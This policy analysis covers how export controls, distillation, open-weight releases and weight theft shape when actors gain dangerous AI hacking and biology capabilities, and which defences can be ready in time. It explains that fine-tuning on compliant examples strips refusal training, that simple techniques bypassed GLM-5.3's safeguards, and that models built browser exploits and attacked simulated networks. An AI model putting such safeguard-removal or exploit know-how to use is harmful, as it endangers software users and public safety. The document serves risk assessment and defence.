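### Learning from a stronger model

A firm can also save compute by distillation. It sends a stronger model thousands or millions of questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives its model worked solutions from the start, whereas under reinforcement learning the model has to find them by trial and error, and many attempts fail.

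In its report on *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), DeepSeek compared two ways of training a model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. The copy it trained by reinforcement learning solved 47% of a set of competition mathematics problems. The copy it trained on answers from its own much larger R1, a method called distillation, solved 73% and took far less computing to train. DeepSeek said that going beyond the strongest existing models may still require better base models and large-scale reinforcement learning, so distillation helps firms that are behind more than those in front.

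The clearest evidence from 2026 of the scale of distillation comes from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

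If each answer contained 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the collection would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $480,000. Distillation on this scale could replace a large part of the costly work that follows pretraining, but it can't replace pretraining itself, so a firm still needs a strong base model and the chips to train it.

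Anthropic's figures don't measure how much the copied answers improved the finished models, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and favours export controls. Measuring the improvement would require two versions of a model, one trained with the copied answers and one without. Scher's high catch-up rates don't isolate the effect of distillation either, because they also reflect benchmark tuning and longer reasoning. Distillation probably lets a follower catch up months sooner, but nobody has shown that it removes the need for chips. It also can't start until outsiders can use the stronger model, so a laboratory delays followers by keeping a model to itself.

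### Matching one capability or keeping pace

A firm may need only one capability, such as finding flaws in software, and be content to get it late. In the earlier example, a firm with 10^25 operations waits 4.2 years at g = 3, or 1.7 years at g = 16, for a capability that first took 10^27. At the price Magic reports, 10^25 operations cost about $30 million, which is about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. A Chinese firm could do the training in a year on rented chips without exceeding the new threshold. If the firm could have paid for 10^26 operations but the controls held it to 10^25, the controls would account for half of its wait.

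A firm that wants to sell the best model has no such date to wait for, because the leaders' largest training runs keep growing, by about fivefold a year. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, spending on those runs has to grow about 3.6-fold a year. The runs are only a small part of a budget like Anthropic's, which is nearly $10 billion a quarter and also covers failed experiments, smaller models and the chips that serve customers. Most firms, including American ones that no export rule affects, can't raise that much money.

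The earlier formula can be adapted to this race. If the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the leader's compute grows by a factor of f a year, the follower's lag is

L = ln(R) / ln(fg)

With f = 5, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is ten months behind at g = 3 and six months behind at g = 16. The lag stays the same if both grow their compute at the same rate. If controls stop the follower from adding compute, R grows fivefold each year, and the lag grows each year by seven months at g = 3 or a little over four months at g = 16. For a frontier target, controls therefore delay a firm more by slowing the growth of its compute than by taking away part of what it already has.

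Some Chinese firms face an even larger ratio, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best public models in December 2026. Distillation, tuning to benchmarks, and a smaller compute gap between Moonshot and its rivals may each explain part of the difference. Three million H200s would roughly double the compute available to Chinese firms, which by the same formula would cut their lag by another two or three months.

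## How do small groups gain access, and when?

A small group can get a dangerous capability by training its own model, downloading one that somebody has published, or obtaining leaked or stolen weights. Its closing time is the earliest date on which one of these becomes possible:

T = min(T_train, T_release, T_leak)

A small group that has to train its own model gains access last. With 10^22 operations, the group in the earlier example waited 10.5 years at g = 3, or 4.2 years at g = 16, for a capability that first took 10^27. If a developer releases a model's weights, the wait can fall to months. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, 580 times as many as the group has. The group would need almost six years at g = 3, or a little over two at g = 16, before it could train a model on that scale. But Moonshot published the weights in January 2026, and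 anyone could download them immediately. Chip controls that doubled the group's training wait would not have delayed its access to those weights.

### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open model's score, finding the first closed model (one whose developer keeps its weights private) that reached it, and counting the time between the two releases. The studies differ mainly in which abilities they test.

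Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index has a separate version for cybersecurity, which is the basis for Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took general scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Another comparison covered 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones. The most detailed hacking tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

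| Measurement | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 2–6 months at release |
| 17 benchmarks, public questions | General | 4–6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, private questions | General | 8–10 months |

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software, with five attempts at each. Eighteen suited someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, and eight required more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier.

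AISI also let the models attack simulated computer networks. One imitates a company with about 20 machines, and the full attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

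Open models' lag behind closed ones in hacking has shrunk. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. By July 2026 it was down to 4 to 7 months, and it has stayed about the same since, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new networks with stronger security, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published in November, matched a closed Anthropic model from June, a lag of about five months. In general ability, by contrast, Edwards and Emberson found a lag of four months in May 2026, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had found the previous October.

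### Why the figures differ

How far an open model trails the best closed models depends partly on the ability tested. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, the model was 95 days behind the best closed models on Raschka's index. But in a joint British and American test published by NIST, the US standards institute, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target program in 41 attempts, while the models best at hacking succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming, which would have raised its general scores more than its hacking scores. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

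Benchmark tuning and leaked test questions raise scores mainly on public benchmarks, which probably explains much of the gap between the public and private figures. But the private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower the models' scores.

Some tests are too easy to separate the strongest models. Epoch AI found that many benchmarks barely showed how much better Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits (programs that use a software flaw to attack a system), because both models scored close to the maximum. On such tests, an open model can appear to have caught up when it hasn't.

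The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. On 4 November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, Raschka put it 64 days behind the closed model it matched. Raschka's figure for 3 December was 93 days, only because the closed model was a month older by then. The 64-day figure is better for estimating when the window closes, because anyone could get the capability from the day the weights came out. Raschka's other release-day figures range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

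These figures all leave out the time a laboratory has a model before telling anyone, so they understate the true lag. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, but the public did not get Fable 5, a model of the same class, until June. Measuring from June instead of April shortens the lag by two months. If a laboratory keeps a model private for three months before releasing it, and an open equivalent follows five months after that release, a small group gets the capability eight months after it first appeared.

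This evidence best fits a gap of about four to ten months between a hacking capability's first appearance and its open release. The measurements cover only gaps that open models have already closed, so the next one could be longer. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April.

### Who decides the release date?

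A few companies decide when small groups get the strongest open models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai published them two weeks later. Z.ai's own figures show that GLM-5.3 scored 54 on a test of building exploits, up from 24 for GLM-5.2.

A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. That ability had led their employer, Anthropic, to restrict Mythos Preview about five months earlier. In one comparison, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The difference is a little clearer on Epoch AI's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch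 Brief*, list GLM-5.3 at 160, GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165, but caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

Restricting Mythos gave defenders a few months with the model before attackers had anything similar. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders used that time to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in arguing in June that progress in open models made the debate over the restriction moot.

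Export controls can still delay small groups indirectly, by slowing the Chinese firms that publish the best open models. But American firms publish weights too, and no export rule limits how many chips they can buy. On 3 December 2026, the American model Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. If every Chinese firm had stopped publishing before Kimi K3.1 Pro and its recent predecessors came out, a small group would have been about three months further behind on that day. The loss could grow, because American firms might publish less without Chinese competition.

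### Running a downloaded model

A downloaded model is useful only to someone who can run it. KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes of memory. Seven RTX 5090s, Nvidia's best gaming cards, have that much together and would have cost less than $18,000 in August 2025. The largest open models need far more memory. Moonshot recommends 64 linked chips for Kimi K3, and these would cost about $2 million at the 2025 price of an H100. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places K3.1 Pro in the same class of about three trillion weights.

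Smaller models fit on a single gaming card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that anyone with one RTX 5090 could run models as good as the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. The best open models of any size were then about three months behind the best closed models, so the need to fit on one card added perhaps three to nine months to the lag.

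Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. The estimate is also more than a year old and doesn't cover long hacking tasks, where small models may do worse. But even twice the estimated lag would only match Toner's couple of years for a gaming laptop, well short of Buterin's five.

The cost of running AI models is falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined archived prices from April 2024 onwards with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, so a model that writes longer answers counts as more expensive even if each token is cheap. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To separate technical progress from price competition, the paper looked at open models alone, since any hosting company can offer them and their price should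 stay close to the cost. Once cheaper hardware is allowed for, better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 3 a year.

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen at widely varying rates. On one set of science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites a report that this price is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology.

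AISI's tests show how little an attempt can cost. One run of 100 million tokens on the simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but it was also cheaper on short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, at 28 cents a task compared with $12.50.

Real software costs more to attack. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six recent versions of the browser without human help, for about $1,000 each, in an offline test environment. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.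 If prices keep falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the same Firefox attack will cost $100 to $200 after one year.

### Why safeguards don't hold

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can monitor requests, block dangerous ones with a separate filter and ban users. These safeguards aren't part of the weights, so a downloaded copy comes without them. The only safeguard left is refusal training, which adjusts the weights so that the model declines harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can reverse this by training the model further on examples in which it complies. The developer can't see that happening and can't recall or repair the copy.

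Attackers often don't need to go that far. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again a few times. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, but none of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM, but the non-profit SaferAI found the same contrast with earlier models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

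A developer can also try to weaken a model's dangerous abilities before publishing it, since restoring a missing ability is harder than removing refusals. Moonshot said in October that it had weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). But the model still matched a closed model from June in AISI's tests, so it remained capable of hacking.

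### Leaks and theft

Weights can also leak without the developer's consent. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Every additional person or company with a copy makes a leak more likely.

Theft takes more effort. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research institute RAND sorted possible attackers into five classes by what they could put into one operation:

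| Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|
| Amateur | One person for a few days, up to $1,000 |
| Professional looking for an easy target | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate, well-funded terrorist organisation or insider | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| State agency, routine operation | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| State agency, top priority | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

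A small group could muster at most the ten people and $1 million. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its security for Claude Opus 4 should stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. At 1 megabit per second, copying out a model the size of Grok 2.5, about 500 gigabytes, would take 46 days.

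If these protections work as described, a small group's best chance of getting the weights is through an employee who copies them or a partner who is careless with them. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, since sharing it would give up the advantage. The window may therefore close for that state years before it closes for small groups, unless the state passes the weights to a proxy.

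Nobody can forecast a leak, but by Commey's arithmetic, leaks affect small groups' access most when no open release is coming. Suppose open developers match a capability after six months on average, and the closed model has a 10% chance a year of leaking. The yearly rates are 2.0 and 0.1, so the chance of a leak shortens the average wait only from 6 months to 5.7. If governments stopped all open releases, the same leak rate would give an average wait of ten years, close to the small group's training wait at g = 3. Better security at laboratories therefore delays access most for capabilities that nobody is going to publish.

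### Training without a data centre

A group with few chips could try to combine them with other people's over the internet. This is hard because chips in a training run constantly exchange updates to the weights, and home or office connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre. Distributed methods address this by having each site train alone for many steps before it shares a compressed update.

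In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens this way. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the run needed about 6 × 10^22 operations, one eight-thousandth of Grok 4's total. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of Grok 4's total.

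If the small group in the example could organise a run as large as Covenant-72B's, its wait would fall from 10.5 to 7 years at g = 3, and from 4.2 to 2.8 years at g = 16. Both waits are still much longer than the wait for a release. The group would also still need to obtain the chips. INTELLECT-1 used up to 112 H100s, and a group planning a crime can't openly invite strangers to contribute theirs. Distributed training matters more to a state or firm that already has many chips and wants to spread them over sites too small for inspectors to notice.

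Compute controls never covered some specialised biology models. A single H100 could repeat the early AlphaFold's training run in about three days. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but it was still 10^23 operations, a thousand times what AlphaFold took.

Larger biology models need a data centre to train, but developers publish those too. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, which can generate DNA sequences, took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, and its weights have been available since February 2025. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Many such genomes are in public databases, so someone with the weights could try to train the model further on them, using a small fraction of the original compute.

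A specialised model costs little, but it gives a novice only limited help. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape but doesn't explain how to make the protein or what to do when an experiment fails. A general language model can help with those questions, and Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools. A small group might therefore need both kinds of model, and it can download both.

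### What still limits small groups

Getting a model doesn't guarantee a successful attack. GLM-5.2 usually stalled around step 11 of 32 in AISI's simulated company network, even though the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An experienced criminal could take over where the model stops, but a novice often could not. The first groups to benefit will probably be those that already know how to break into networks and want to do it faster or more often.

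By 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert took this as an argument against banning open models. Lambert reconsidered the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), after a run of severe software flaws came to light later that month. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence either way. Five weeks is a short time for a group to plan and carry out an attack and for investigators to trace it, and a group that runs a model on its own machines leaves no records with the developer.

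Biological weapons also require materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, which a group can't get by downloading a model. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, nobody fell ill, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. A good language model might have warned the cult about the strain, but the cult would still have had to obtain a dangerous one.

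Money matters most for large-scale attacks. A small group can afford one $1,000 Firefox exploit, and the same exploit may work on everyone who hasn't updated the browser. Searching thousands of programs for flaws would cost millions of dollars at that price, although the cost falls every year. A state or a large firm can run such a search now.

Saving money can also increase the risk of getting caught. Renting chips is cheaper than buying 64 of them, but the hosting company has payment details and may notice what its customer is doing. Running a smaller model on gaming cards avoids those records but provides weaker help. The group can still expose itself through the attack, by breaking into a monitored network, ordering biological materials or trying to collect a ransom.

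## Which defences are needed first against each kind of actor?

Compute controls delay a threat from a given class of actor, but the delay helps only if a defence against that threat can be in place before the window closes for that class.

### The lead-time test

Closing time T runs from the day a capability first appears, but defenders can't start preparing until somebody warns them. Suppose the warning comes w months after the capability appears, defenders take d months to decide what to do, and the work then takes L months. The bridge holds if

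d + L < T − w

For both sides, time is counted from the first warning. A laboratory that keeps a new capability secret for three months deprives everyone else of three months of preparation. A forecast made before the capability exists makes w negative and adds preparation time. Toner therefore praises AI companies for running trials of how much their models help people make bioweapons.

Compute controls lengthen T, but this changes the outcome only for a defence that would otherwise have been slightly late. By the earlier formula, cutting an actor's compute tenfold adds 2.1 years at a catch-up rate of 3. That is enough time for a defence that would have been a year late, but not for one that needs another decade.

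Few defences are ever complete, so "in place" has to mean that they protect most of the likely targets.

### Hacking by small groups

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos Preview. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Defenders therefore had a little under five months between the first public warning and the day anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

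Official warnings came later. On 22 June, the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies, known as the Five Eyes, issued a joint call to action. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) put the timeline at "not years, it is months". It urged organisations to take five steps:

- disconnect systems that don't need to be online
- install security fixes faster
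- deal with old systems that no longer get fixes
- tighten control over who can log in to what
- rehearse the response to a break-in

An organisation that waited for this statement had about ten weeks left before GLM-5.3 came out.

Ten weeks is enough to fix one known flaw, but many organisations take longer. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025. CyberScoop reports that their median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists as already in use by attackers, down from 38%. These figures predate Mythos, so patching was already getting worse before the models made flaws much easier to find.

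### What Glasswing found and what got fixed

The project's roughly 50 initial partners were mostly large technology companies and other owners of important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, and several were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

Open-source software is harder to repair because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and, by the same date, had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked the company to slow its reports down. People also have to check each finding before it is reported. By October, Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of its over 29,000 candidate flaws, according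 to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

The gap between findings and fixes then widened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in early November, 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

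Those numbers understate how much was repaired. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found in September that the ledger listed 202 fixes while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. The public figures also leave out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in June that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check (Schneier, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). His complaint about secrecy now looks better supported than his complaint about patching, at least for firms that own their code.

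Open-source projects have a backlog of unpatched flaws by any count. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by 30 November, 629 of 5,087 flaws in 680 projects had confirmed patches. If that figure continues the dashboard's count, which was 421 in early September, maintainers were fixing about 17 flaws a week. At that rate, the other 4,458 would take about five years.

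Many of those flaws matter less than the total suggests. Garrity found that, of the flaws both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, confirmed one of five findings from Mythos as a vulnerability. Defenders need to work out quickly which flaws an attacker could use, but they don't have to clear the whole list in five months.

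### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, shows how long a single important repair can take. A developer noticed the first signs of a memory problem in 2024, while fixing something else. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody fixed it then because no one knew a way to exploit it, every proposed repair risked breaking other software or slowing PHP down, and the security team could act only by consensus.

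On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif separately reported that an attacker could use the problem to take over a server. The foundation made the repair its top priority and released it 71 days later, on 21 October. GLM-5.3 was available for about eight of those ten weeks. Two teams reported the same cause on the same day, so a third could easily have found it too.

Attackers probably knew about the two flaws before the patches came out. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October. Three days later, the flaws' identification numbers leaked online, which forced the foundation to bring the release forward. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*), and Japanese banks did the same (Constantin,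 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Switching a site off is the fastest defence, but few organisations can do without their site for long.

The feared wave of break-ins didn't come. By 26 October, one laboratory's decoy servers had logged more than 50,000 attack requests, and a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys he had deliberately made easy to break into. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real target. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) attributes this to the decision to give large web hosts the fix before publishing it, and to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

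Giving a few big hosts the fix early is worth copying because it protects many sites within the time available, but it doesn't help owners of neglected servers. PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. Two days after the October release, somebody published another flaw that lets attackers run code on a server. PHP's developers were still preparing the fix for that flaw on 19 November, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*.

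Against small groups, the most urgent measures are those that don't depend on any particular patch, such as taking old systems off the internet and requiring a second proof of identity at login. An organisation can do much of this in weeks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a single hacker with little skill who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often giving the models only vague instructions and leaving them to find the exposed services. These measures would probably have stopped some of those attacks.

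### Biological attack by small groups

OpenAI warned much earlier, in February 2025, that its models could soon help novices make known pathogens. If open models followed four to ten months behind, as they do in hacking, small groups could download comparable advice between June and December 2025. This is a weak estimate, because nobody has measured the lag for biology. But a group also needs materials and laboratory skill, and defences can still block access to both.

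Toner lists the main candidate defences: screening synthetic DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks and preparing vaccines. She offers the list as a sketch and gives no lead times, but the covid-19 pandemic and the history of the American screening rules provide rough ones.

| Defence | What happened before | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | US rule ordered in October 2023, due to apply from April 2025 | 1.5–3 years |
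| Protective masks | About 12 million N95 masks in the US stockpile in March 2020, against an estimated need of 3.5 billion | 1–3 years |
| Outbreak detection | US wastewater programme began about six months into the pandemic | Months for known diseases, years for unknown ones |
| Vaccines | Moderna's vaccine authorised 11 months after the virus's genome became public | About a year after an outbreak starts |

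Screening DNA orders comes first because it works before anyone falls ill. Most large companies that make DNA to order already voluntarily compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A US rule would have required anyone with federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the United States entered 2026 without a replacement. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, but EU laws usually take a year or more to pass and longer to apply.

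When screening is voluntary, an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. The software also needs regular updates. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening programs missed many of them. The suppliers' updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

Masks are the simplest item to prepare, because they protect against an airborne disease whatever its genome. 3M doubled its worldwide output to about 100 million masks a month early in the pandemic. At that rate, making 3.5 billion would have taken it almost three years, so a government has to buy them in advance. Reusable respirators would reduce the number needed.

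Detection is less advanced. Wastewater programmes mostly test for diseases that officials already have in mind. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an engineered virus, but by 2025 only small programmes did this routinely.

A vaccine against an unknown virus can't be ready before the attack, so governments have to prepare the factories, trial networks and legal procedures instead. Even after Moderna's success, it took until August 2021, 19 months after scientists published the coronavirus genome, for half of all Americans to be fully vaccinated. An international programme aims to cut the time to a usable vaccine to 100 days. But in August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna makes.

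By December 2026, 22 months after OpenAI's warning, a screening law could have been in force if governments had kept to the original American schedule. Most of the time lost on this threat was d, the time spent deciding.

### Firms

A firm that develops a dangerous capability seldom wants to attack anyone. It is more likely to publish the weights without enough testing, let somebody steal them or use the model carelessly. A frontier laboratory has the capability from the day it appears, so defences against these failures have to be ready before training ends.

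Securing the weights is the most urgent of these defences, because a theft can also give other actors the model before they could build their own. Laboratories can already protect their weights from criminals, if Anthropic's account of its own security is right. Protecting them from a determined state would take years of work on hardware, buildings and staff vetting. A laboratory that starts after its model becomes dangerous will therefore be too late to keep it from states, though perhaps not from criminals.

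Laws on reporting and audits take effect in stages:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | EU duties for the largest general-purpose models: risk assessment, incident reports and protection of the weights |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 |
| 9 December 2026 | EU product liability rules that cover software |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act |
| 2028 | Annual independent audits under Illinois's SB 315 |

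Illinois is the first American state to require audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The governor signed the law in July 2026, and the audits start a year and a half later. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability falls about fivefold at a catch-up rate of 3 a year, or 64-fold at a rate of 16. The audits will cover the leading laboratories, while smaller firms learn to train models as capable as those the laboratories had in 2026.

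Incident reports have a much shorter lead time and also help other defenders by giving them the first warning. A report within 72 hours is most useful when the firm has discovered a capability that nobody expected. But the reporting rules mainly cover things that have already gone wrong, and a firm can discover a dangerous capability in testing without any incident.

Liability gives even a small firm a reason to be careful. Under the new EU rules, someone injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. But the rules exempt free and open-source software supplied non-commercially, an exemption that may cover some published models. An attack using a start-up's model may also cause far more damage than the start-up could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit works best on rich companies.

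These laws might not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3. An understanding between governments about testing models before open release would influence Chinese developers more than an American audit would. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes shared US–Chinese guidelines on what models may help with, so that criminals can't just use models from the country with laxer rules.

### States

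Controls delay China's access to a fixed capability by a year or two at most. Neither a patch nor a lawsuit will stop a government that has decided to use that capability, but deterrence might. Nuclear powers can already retaliate, so deterring an open attack requires almost no lead time. Deterrence works less well against a hack, because the victim first has to prove who did it. Chan warns that a small group could disguise an attack to look as if another country had launched it, and suggests an emergency line between Washington and Beijing to prevent retaliation against the wrong target. The two governments could set one up in months, and in September they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents.

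Infrastructure takes longer to harden. A state can pay specialists to find flaws nobody else knows about, so operators of power grids and water systems have to assume that some attacks will get through. They need manual controls, separate networks and spare parts. Large power transformers are made to order, and a utility may wait two years or more for one. A hardening programme that started at the time of the Five Eyes warning would probably still be running in 2029, well after China could have matched the models that prompted the warning.

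Verification will take at least a few years to set up. That is too slow if the aim is to keep a fixed capability out of reach. It may be quick enough if the aim is to keep China behind the frontier, because China is unlikely to match American chip output before the 2030s. In that case, compute controls have a real chance of lasting until verification is ready, provided that talks begin soon and AI doesn't speed up chipmaking too much.

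### Post-quantum cryptography

Protecting communications takes the longest preparation. Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so in 2016 the American standards institute NIST began looking for replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. It published the first standards in August 2024. British guidance from 2025 tells organisations to identify by 2028 which systems need changing, move the most important ones to the new cryptography by 2031 and finish by 2035, 19 years after the search began.

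AI has shortened the time available to switch to post-quantum cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that unreleased models at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld the methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and say the weaknesses don't affect the newer American post-quantum standards. Both companies will complete their own switch in the first half of 2027. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA had told the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs.

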